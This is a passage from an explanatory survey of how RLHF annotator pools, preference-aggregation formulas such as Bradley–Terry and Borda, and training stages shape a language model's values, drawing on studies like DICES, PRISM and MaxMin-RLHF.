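Rating tweets differs from judging an AI assistant. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. Most annotation projects get three to five ratings per conversation, too few to tell a group difference from an individual one. One part of DICES has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from annotators in the United States and India. In the other part, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations for harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnic group, and later removed 19 people whose work looked careless.

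Everyone in the second part rated the same conversations, so differences between the groups can't come from having seen different material. The groups differed in how much their members agreed with each other, but which group agreed most depended on the statistic. Latino annotators agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, and White annotators agreed most by two other measures. The dataset has more than 36,000 sets of ratings, but they come from only 104 people. Each of the four largest ethnic groups had between 21 and 25 members, so a few unusually strict people could move a group's average.

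*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) used statistical models to look for demographic patterns in safety ratings of this kind. Race and ethnicity had a clear effect only in combination with gender or the severity of the conversation. South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. A developer who filled a quota of "Asian" annotators could therefore end up with a stricter pool or a more lenient one. Models that included these combinations described the pattern better than simpler models but predicted ratings only about as well.

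Each part of DICES draws on one or two countries, while PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, covers 75. Its 1,500 participants held about 8,000 live conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. They chose what to talk about, which makes the data realistic but makes groups harder to compare. If Kenyan and German participants gave different average scores, they might have different standards, or they might have asked about different things and received better or worse answers. PRISM is a good source on what different people want from a chatbot, but it is much harder to use it to estimate how much of the variation in judgments follows demographic lines.

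### Classifiers trained on different groups' judgments

A difference between groups matters for training only if a model learns it. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) tested this with judgments about fair content moderation. They showed annotators two comments, often toxic, that were nearly identical but mentioned different groups of people, such as two religions. The annotators said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. They also guessed what the average American would say.

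The study recruited 1,000 people, each of whom judged 20 pairs. The researchers chose the 1,500 pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed most, so people would probably disagree less on ordinary cases. Education made the most consistent difference. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for people with only a high-school education as for people with a bachelor's degree. If half of the graduates accepted it, about 44% of the high-school group would. Age and being a political independent had effects of similar size. Race, gender and LGBTQ+ identity had no significant effect on people's own judgments. The topic had a larger effect than most of these traits. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.68 times as high when the comments differed by gender as when they differed by race.

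Lerner and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on the labels from each group. To have enough data, they added an older dataset, which mostly recorded guesses about the average American's opinion, so the classifiers learned those guesses rather than the annotators' own opinions. Depending on the group, people's own opinions matched their guesses between 73% and 90% of the time.

A classifier trained on one group's labels was generally not the best predictor of that group's judgments, as it should have been if each group had a distinctive standard. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the classifier trained on White annotators' labels scored 58.4% at predicting non-White annotators, while the one trained on non-White annotators' own labels scored 55.6%. Classifiers trained on Democrats' and Republicans' labels predicted Republicans equally well, at about 59%. Some groups were easier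 to predict whichever labels the classifier was trained on, perhaps because their members disagreed less with each other or had supplied more data.

Still, the classifiers' accuracy on a shared test set differed significantly according to the gender, race or age of the people who had labeled the training data. So changing the annotators changes the classifier, but doesn't necessarily make it reflect the new group's views.

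The researchers also combined the group classifiers' predictions by vote, giving each group equal weight regardless of how many labels it had supplied. The combined classifier did better than a single classifier trained on all the data for eight of nine broad groups and nine of 24 narrower combinations. The gain may not come from fairer representation, because combining several models often improves accuracy whatever they were trained on. Well-represented groups also benefited, including White Democratic women aged 38 and over.

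### Predicting a group and predicting a person

The main counter-evidence comes from *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025). The researchers combined five datasets, including the 350-conversation part of DICES. Together, these contain about 147,000 ratings of offensiveness, politeness, safety, sentiment and intimacy from 2,614 US annotators. The researchers fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how a particular annotator would rate a particular text. One version received only the text, another also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and an arbitrary ID number for the annotator.

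When the model had been trained on other ratings by the same people, demographic details improved its predictions a little and the annotator's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID didn't improve them further. When the model had to predict ratings by people who weren't in its training data, demographics hardly helped.

The researchers suspected that the model had been using demographics to identify individual annotators. An annotator who is the only Black woman in her seventies with a graduate degree can be recognized from that description, while 86 annotators in one dataset were White women in their fifties with some college education. The gains came mainly from annotators with unique profiles. The model showed no consistent improvement for common profiles, where a real demographic pattern should have helped.

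This is strong evidence against the popular shortcut of having a language model stand in for a group by telling it to answer as, say, a young Hispanic man. It is weaker evidence that background doesn't matter. For the safety task, the model had to learn any demographic pattern from just 86 people, although the sentiment task had more than 1,000 and the result was similar. The four traits also left out politics and racial attitudes, which had the strongest associations in the 2021 toxicity study. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a conflicting 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings and ID numbers made them worse.

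Group averages can differ even when group membership barely helps predict an individual's choice. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer answer B on the care-home question. Guessing each person's choice from their group would be right only 55% of the time, and group membership would account for just 1% of the variation in choices. But if a developer asks 1,000 people from one group and takes the majority answer, the result will almost certainly be B for the first group and A for the second. With panels of five, B wins about 59% of the time in the first group and 41% in the second.

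Inferring an individual's views from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. The reverse mistake is to conclude that the make-up of a pool is irrelevant because annotators' backgrounds predict their individual judgments poorly. Preference training uses many thousands of comparisons, so it is closer to the panel of 1,000 than to a guess about one person. A small but consistent bias in annotators' judgments can end up in the reward model, though how much depends on how training handles disagreement.

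### Whether the answers are settled preferences

All of these studies treat a rating as a sign of what the annotator values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this assumption is often wrong. They draw on decades of survey research, starting with a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave seemingly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Some people have no view and answer out of politeness, while others form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

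Annotators may also understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, comforting. If two groups read the word differently, they could share the same values and still produce different averages, and testing each person for consistency would not reveal this. Clearer instructions would then close the gap better than recruiting different annotators would.

One PRISM participant saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which somebody scored the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions do not describe PRISM as a whole. They also report that 136 of 683 pairs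 of similar items in PRISM, about 20%, received conflicting scores from the same person. But only 65 of those pairs involved the same answer. The rest involved different answers, which a person could reasonably score differently.

PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to fulfill various requests, provides cleaner evidence but for few prompts. For three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, about 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls 100 and a rewording of it 0.

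Ghafouri and colleagues then divided the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The paper's main result is that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, in simulated panels of five. Its appendix suggests a lower number. Of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 flip when only the consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the inconsistent half does. The 18.6% appears to be the two counts added together, so filtering out the inconsistent half alone would flip about 11%, which is still a lot for a change unrelated to demographics.

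A more serious problem is that the measure of inconsistency may treat careful judgment as unreliability. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who gives 10 to a mild privacy question and 90 to a dangerous one therefore looks less consistent than someone who gives every privacy question 80, even though the first person may just be drawing finer distinctions. A developer who removed the annotators who looked inconsistent would get a stricter pool, and so would be choosing between values while appearing only to clean the data. The paper leaves open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

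Demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. A developer therefore can't avoid it by recruiting annotators from a different group, and has no good reason to expect more of it from a more diverse pool.

An annotator's judgment might also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under prolonged stress may start to reward different answers. Random lapses tend to cancel out across many annotators, but strain that shifts everyone's judgments in the same direction would not. Even a perfectly representative pool would have this problem if everyone in it worked under the same bad conditions. The hypothesis is still untested, though there is a plan for testing it.

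### The demand for representative pools

When annotators answer inconsistently, a representative pool has to be larger and so costs more, but it is still useful. Suppose half of the annotators in the care-home example choose at random. The first group's support for B falls from 55% to 52.5%, and the second group's rises from 45% to 47.5%. The gap is half as wide, so a developer needs about four times as many people to detect it with the same confidence, but the first group still favors B more than the second does. Adding annotators averages out the random choices, but it doesn't correct a pool drawn entirely from the first group, which will favor B at any size. If hardly anyone has a view on a question, such as how to score a greeting, no pool will produce a meaningful preference, whoever is in it. It makes sense to repeat some items first to find out which questions people answer consistently.

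The evidence supports demographic quotas less strongly. The surveys of OpenAI's and Anthropic's early annotators covered traits such as race, gender, age and education, but not politics or moral beliefs. A developer could match the census on every trait in those surveys and still have a politically lopsided pool. The 641 participants in the 2021 toxicity study were 59% liberal and 29% conservative, even though the researchers had recruited for political diversity. A random sample of the public would include beliefs roughly in proportion to how common they are, without anyone having to list them first. Where that isn't practical, developers could ask annotators directly about the attitudes that matter for the task, as Sap and colleagues recommend in their 2021 paper.

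The number of annotators also matters. If individual habits predict ratings better than demographics do, Anthropic's early data has a problem whatever the annotators' backgrounds, because a few people produced most of it. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* recommends large and varied pools of annotators. When money is limited, it recommends having each person rate fewer items so that more people can rate each one.

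All of this assumes annotators are there to supply evidence about what people think. If they are meant to have authority, the third role Coyne distinguishes, the case for a representative pool doesn't depend on these effect sizes. Even if two groups chose B equally often, the group that nobody asked could still object that it had no say.

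## How conflicting judgments become one reward

Even with a perfectly representative pool of annotators, a developer has to combine their conflicting judgments into a single reward model. Standard preference training does this with a formula that treats every choice as a noisy measurement of one underlying quality, so it handles a disagreement about family duty the same way as an accidental click. Whether the reward model reflects a minority's view depends partly on settings that developers choose for other reasons.

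### The formulas

For a question x, the reward model gives each answer y a number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts the difference between two of these numbers into the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance of choosing A is 50%. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is three points higher, the chance is 95%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the predictions.

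The developer fits the reward model by minimizing a loss:

Loss = −average of ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is over all stored comparisons. In each comparison, y⁺ is the answer the annotator chose and y⁻ is the one the annotator rejected. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. It doesn't depend on who made each choice, so it is the same whether 40 of 100 people choose B or one person, asked 100 times, chooses B 40 times.

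The final step adjusts the language model, π, where π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to question x. Training looks for the π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the answers π writes, and π₀ is the starting model, usually the SFT model. The second part is the penalty for drifting. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the answers π writes, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The positive number β sets how heavily drift counts against the reward. (Some papers use β for the inverse of this weight.)

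If training finds the exact optimum, the result is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims at the same optimum.

### How a 40% minority disappears

Suppose a representative sample of a country answers the care-home question, and 60% prefer answer A, that children owe their parents care at home, while 40% prefer answer B, that the choice belongs to the family. The best-fitting reward gap between A and B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, because that is the value at which σ equals 0.6.

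Suppose also that the starting model gives each answer half the time. After training, the odds of A against B are (0.6/0.4) raised to the power of 1/β. At β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model gives A 60% of the time and matches the population. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98% of the time.

| β | How often the model gives A if 60% prefer it | How often the model gives A if 51% prefer it |
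| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 98% |

The sample was representative and the reward model learned the 60–40 split exactly. The minority's answer disappeared in the last step, because training favors the answer with the higher reward rather than reproducing the proportions. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse and show that with no penalty, the model gives the majority's answer every time, even when the majority is only 51%. Recruiting more people from an underrepresented group would therefore do little for its members on this question unless it changed which answer had the majority.

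A large β also causes problems, because it keeps the trained model close to the starting model. If 60% of people prefer A but the starting model gave A only 20% of the time, then at β = 1 the trained model would give A about 27% of the time. Xiao and colleagues treat this as a bias in itself, since nobody has yet aligned the starting model with anyone's preferences.

The minority's view can also be lost earlier, before the reward model is trained. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that when several annotators judge the same pair of responses, many prominent deployments keep only the majority's verdict and discard the disagreement as noise. If 40% of annotators preferred response B, the reward model would learn only that A beat B.

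When everyone cares equally and has to use the same model, collapse to the majority's answer satisfies more people than reproducing the split in their preferences. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a model that always gives A gives 60% of them the answer they prefer. If it randomly gives A 60% of the time and B the rest, only 52% get the answer they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But with collapse, the same people may lose on every question where they are outnumbered.

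Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that a fully optimized model reproduces the reward model's proportions. In tests on two small language models, a measure of mismatch with the reward model was 29% and 41% lower than with standard RLHF. The method produces the 52% outcome but keeps both views among the model's answers. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get opposite advice by chance.

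### Three answers and the Borda count

With three or more possible answers, the majority's favorite can lose. Suppose we add answer C, that a care home is usually the better choice. 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and annotators compare every pair equally often. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer each row's answer to each column's.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
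| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Most people rank A first, so it beats each of the others head-to-head. But B gets the highest reward because it has the best average, helped by the fact that everyone prefers it to C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these numbers puts B about 0.3 points above A. If the model were equally likely to give each answer before training, then with β = 0.1 it would give B about 95% of the time afterward. The fitted reward model would also predict that 42% of people prefer A to B, though 60% do.

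*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when annotators differ in ways a reward model's inputs don't record, the model ranks answers by their average win rate. This is equivalent to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives each candidate points according to its place in each voter's ranking.

The proof uses the fact that, at the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each answer's reward is zero, which is true only if the answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so the answer with the higher actual rate must have the higher reward. In the example, the fitted model predicts all three average win rates correctly but still gets the comparison between A and B wrong.

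The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models score answers from features that many answers share. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that this constraint can make a simple reward model score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

A sensible reason to use Borda is that it favors broadly acceptable answers over answers that one group loves and another hates. In the example, nobody ranks B last. Critics object that the rule rewards blandness. Many people would probably accept B as a fair compromise on the care-home question, but a developer who used the standard loss would get that compromise without having deliberately chosen it.

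The outcome also depends on which answers the annotators see. If the SFT model writes the answers for comparison, B gets a higher reward than A only if C, which nobody ranks first, makes up more than a fifth of what the model writes.

Language models make this problem worse because they readily produce many paraphrases of one answer. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that Borda handles such near-copies, or clones, badly. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. It depends on a measure of similarity between answers, which the developer has to choose.

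### What comparisons cannot reveal

Whether B was the right choice in the example depends on how strongly people feel, which their rankings don't record. Suppose the 60% value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the 40% value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. B then has an average value of 0.94, against 0.60 for A. Suppose instead that the 60% value B at only 0.1, with A and C unchanged, while the 40% value B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0.8. B's average falls to 0.46 and A's rises to 0.92. Every ranking is the same in both cases, so no method that uses only rankings can tell them apart.

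Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income customers would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The trained chatbot mentions the grants less, which saves most users a little time but seriously harms those who need the money. Preference training still ranks answers by their average value if disagreement affects every answer in the same random way. The grant case does not meet that condition because one group cares much more than the other about one answer.

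Recent theoretical work measures this loss as distortion. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average value any model could achieve to the average value the method's model achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average, while a distortion of 2 means people may get only half the value that was possible. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) apply this measure to preference training in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They describe the standard reward model as representing a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices, and ask how well a model trained for this user serves real users.

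The paper assumes that each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A number s measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the drift penalty.) When s is high, someone who slightly prefers A chooses it almost as often as someone who strongly prefers it, so choices reveal little about how strongly people feel.

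With one comparison from each person, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

once the number of possible answers is large. This is about 1.08 when s is 1 and about 2.5 when s is 5. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. The proof uses a small minority who care intensely about one answer and a majority who care very little about any of them. The sizes of the groups make every head-to-head comparison come out even, so nothing in the data identifies the answer that matters.

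Nash learning, an alternative to standard RLHF, achieves this bound. It drops the single score and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Standard RLHF does worse, with a worst-case distortion of at least about s when s is large and there is no drift penalty. With a limit on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially in s, because the reward model may be accurate about answers that annotators saw often but wrong about the ones the starting model gives.

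These are constructed worst cases, not estimates of how much today's chatbots lose. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when annotators compare answers sampled from the starting model, which is closer to normal practice. Their result for every method is more robust because it concerns missing information rather than the details of an algorithm.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports a related weakness in RLHF. Giving one source of training data slightly more weight changes total welfare. At the RLHF solution, these effects average to zero across sources, but welfare is highest only if each effect is zero. A developer could therefore still increase welfare by giving some sources more weight and others less.

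Some of the missing information takes little effort to collect. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these apart, and Anthropic's early annotators each made far more than two. But the standard loss can't use this extra information because it doesn't keep track of who made each choice.

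### Proposed repairs and their costs

Researchers have proposed changing almost every part of this process. None of the proposals removes the conflict between the 60% and the 40%, so each still needs a way to settle it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose the mildest change, called distributional preference learning. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, with a wider range for more contested answers. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. The method still detected the conflict between the two criteria, since the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

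The researchers then ranked answers by the low end of their score ranges. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one on 25% of jailbreak prompts, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A cautious version of the new model did so on 13%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train a chatbot with them.

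Caution suits safety questions, where one serious objection may be enough to reject an answer. It works less well for the care-home question, where it would give a veto to whichever group objected most strongly and push the model toward answers that nobody minds. A developer can also use the ranges only to find contested questions, but must still decide what to do about them.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sort annotators into groups by their choices, train a reward model for each group, and repeatedly adjust the language model to help whichever group is currently doing worst. They first showed how a single reward model can fail a minority, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large,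 this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

After ordinary training on the ten-to-one data, the language model's answers beat the original model's in 45% of comparisons by the minority's standards and 55% by the majority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 60% and 57.5%. The test used only 50 prompts, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the minority's gain is fairly large. The majority apparently lost nothing, which suggests the groups' tastes were compatible. The tastes in a smaller experiment were also easy to satisfy together, since one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones.

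Answers A and B are not compatible in this way. If each group gets a value of 1 from its preferred answer and 0 from the other, protecting the worst-off group means giving each answer half the time, whether the minority is 40% or 1% of the total. The method therefore gives up majority rule and, when the minority is small, much of the average satisfaction. The result also depends on how many groups the developer looks for.

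There is also a technical difficulty, because people's choices determine only the differences between rewards. A developer can add any constant to one group's rewards without changing the choices they predict, but doing so can change which group counts as worst off. Someone therefore has to decide how to compare satisfaction across groups, which the choices don't determine.

A third approach avoids the conflict by giving different people different answers. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) infers a hidden description of each user and trains the reward model and language model to depend on it. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) develops a similar method that infers the description from a few of the user's comparisons. If the inference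 is right, everyone in the care-home example gets the answer they prefer, instead of only 60% of them.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the strongest guarantee so far. Their method trains one model whose answers depend on the user's groups, and it achieves the best possible worst-case distortion for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. Average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which means the group got roughly 93% of the value it could have had instead of 78%. Rating coffee is very different from judging advice on moral questions, so these results may not carry over.

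The model needs data on which groups a user belongs to when it answers, which raises privacy problems. If the groups are demographic, the model will often mispredict what the user thinks, since race, age and education predict individual judgments poorly. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalized models may also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Answers can also affect people other than the user. For example, a model that gives each adult child an answer matching their existing opinion of care homes leaves out the view of a parent who disagrees.

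Conitzer and colleagues propose keeping one model but choosing the voting rule openly. In one version, jurors each rank the same answers, an explicit rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. In another, the developer trains a model to predict how different people would rate an answer, then combines the predicted ratings for a representative sample of the affected population.

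The choice of rule can matter a lot. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, and three sensible rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that any rule for combining rankings of three or more options must make one person a dictator if it satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. In the care-home example, a rule that picks the option that wins every head-to-head contest would choose A, as Nash learning would. This respects the majority, but it always gives the other 40% the answer they rank last.

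Voting also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two annotators rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. By reporting 0, the third can pull the average down from 5 to 4. If the developer uses the median, the result stays at 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda can be manipulated this way too, so the incentive already exists in ordinary RLHF for any annotator who understands how it works. Juries are also more expensive, because several people have to rank the same answers.

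### Whether deployed models use these methods

No developer of a widely used chatbot appears to have said publicly that it trains with any of these repairs. The experiments above used small models or simulated annotators, or were about coffee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists personalization, MaxMin-RLHF, Nash learning and related voting methods, and describes some of the connections to social choice as "preprint-level rather than settled practice". *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) finds many papers that measure the mismatch between models and populations, but few that try to train a model's answers to match a population's distribution of values.

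Companies publish little about their training, so some may use such methods without saying so. The closest public example is personalization after training. Brodkey and colleagues note that chatbots with user accounts already have access to custom instructions, settings and memories of earlier conversations. A user who has told the chatbot about their religious views may well get a different answer about care homes. But the underlying model still has the defaults from its training, and most users probably never write any instructions.

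Some evidence suggests that the choice would matter in practice. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) varied who rated the answers, the rating scale, the way of combining disagreements and the training method, and found that the resulting models behaved differently.

### Disagreements that should not be preserved

These repairs all assume that the minority's view deserves some weight, but sometimes one side is wrong. Suppose 60% of annotators pick the correct dose of a medicine and 40% pick a dangerous one. A model that reproduced this split would give dangerous advice 40% of the time. Giving the majority's answer 98% of the time, as in the first worked example, would be much better, and giving it every time would be best.

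Majorities are often good at settling facts. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 annotators is right about 98% of the time. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on this effect as one reason to expect voting to make feedback more accurate. The effect fails when people share a misconception. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention annotators who make mistakes on difficult topics, prefer simple but misleading answers to scientific questions, or deliberately give high ratings to unethical answers. On a technical question, a few experts may be right and everyone else wrong. Weighting annotators by expertise would then work better than any method that counts them equally.

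Prejudice is a harder case. In the 2021 toxicity study, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive. If MaxMin-RLHF identified these people as a group, it would train the model to satisfy them whenever they were the worst-off group, and the method includes no test of whether their standard is a good one. Similarly, Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving more weight to intense preferences would help the low-income students in their example, but that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

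So a developer has to exclude some judgments. Ordinary RLHF already does this by outvoting them, but that removes a prejudice only where the people who hold it are a minority, and it removes the views of a mistreated minority just as easily. It seems better to rule out certain answers explicitly, as Google did with its safety rules for LaMDA, and to use an aggregation method for the remaining disagreements.

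Whoever decides which judgments count as errors gains a lot of power. Conitzer and colleagues worry that a company able to "correct" feedback for human error could also remove feedback it finds inconvenient. González Barman and colleagues argue that factual and moral judgments are usually intertwined, so they can't be cleanly separated. They propose including more perspectives instead, because people often notice a blind spot only when someone with a different view points it out. This should work well for errors that only some groups make, but less well for errors that nearly everyone makes.

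The care-home question shows how the two kinds of judgment mix. One annotator may choose A because of what they believe children owe their parents. Another may choose it because they believe care homes usually neglect their residents, and would switch to B if they learned otherwise. Both choices are stored as the same comparison, so a developer who wants to respect the first reason and correct the second has to ask annotators for their reasons. Conitzer and colleagues sketch one method, in which annotators justify their rankings by scoring each answer against a fixed list of principles. The developer would then need a fair way to choose the principles.

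## At which stage of training a model acquires its values

Critics who complain about unrepresentative annotators assume that the annotators' comparisons give a model its values. Researchers can test this on open models whose developers release a copy, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. They ask the base model, the SFT model and the finished model the same questions and see at which stage the answers change. In most of these tests, the answers change most during SFT, before anyone has compared two answers. Preference training usually changes them less, and some tendencies are already present in the base model.

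### Dialects, languages and national opinions

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine models: two base models, Mistral and Meta's Llama 2, and three SFT models and four finished chatbots built from them. Only one chatbot, Llama 2 Chat, had learned from human comparisons; GPT-4 had supplied the judgments for the other three (Tülu 2, Zephyr and Starling).

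In the first test, the models read transcripts of a game in which one player hints at a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and they had to guess the word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Llama 2 guessed about 5% of the words correctly in every dialect and Mistral about 8%, with a gap between dialects of roughly one percentage point. After the full training process, the gap was as large as 17.1 points.

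Most of this gap appeared during SFT. One SFT model built on Mistral gained 29.3 points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian English and 15.2 on Indian English. Another gained 36.3, 27.9 and 20.3 points on the same three dialects. Preference training then changed the scores much less. Zephyr improved significantly on American English, while Starling's changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

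SFT raised accuracy for all three groups of speakers, so the harm is relative. The gap before SFT was small partly because a model that almost never guesses the word can't do much worse for one group than for another. SFT may have exposed a weakness in Indian and Nigerian English that already existed after pretraining.

Results in other languages were better than one might expect. On a reading comprehension test in nine languages, no model got significantly worse in any of them, and most improved. On a harder test, which required extracting the answer from a passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

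Ryan and colleagues trace this to the SFT data. Tülu's developers meant to build an English assistant, but 13.1% of its SFT examples were in other languages, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Zephyr's SFT data was 99.9% English. All four chatbots got worse at extracting answers in Bengali, by 0.8 to 12.7 points. Tülu's data contained 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's contained none.

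The third test, which comes closest to measuring values, compared each model's answers to 245 survey questions with the answers pollsters had collected in seven countries. Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, while Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to American opinion than to Nigerian. The gap in favor of American opinion also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 relative to China. The other chatbots showed similar trends, and all of them shifted from matching Nigerian opinion more closely to matching American opinion more closely. Agreement with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to the United States.

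These are differences between countries, so they would also grow if a model moved closer to people in every country but fastest toward Americans. Meta never released the SFT version of Llama 2 Chat, so outsiders can't tell how much of its shift came from SFT and how much from RLHF. But the shift also occurred in models trained on GPT-4's comparisons, so American annotators comparing answers can't be the whole explanation.

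### How quickly SFT changes a model's stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained their own models and measured the models' stances during training. They took 550 questions from PRISM, the 75-country dataset of chatbot conversations, with 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and family values. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic. If the average for "neutral" on immigration goes from 0.3 to 0.5, the model's stance has drifted by 0.2. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

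They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two popular SFT datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an OpenAI model wrote. Training a Llama model with three billion parameters on WildChat raised its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of the increase came in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but it raised the model's support for immigration by 0.15.

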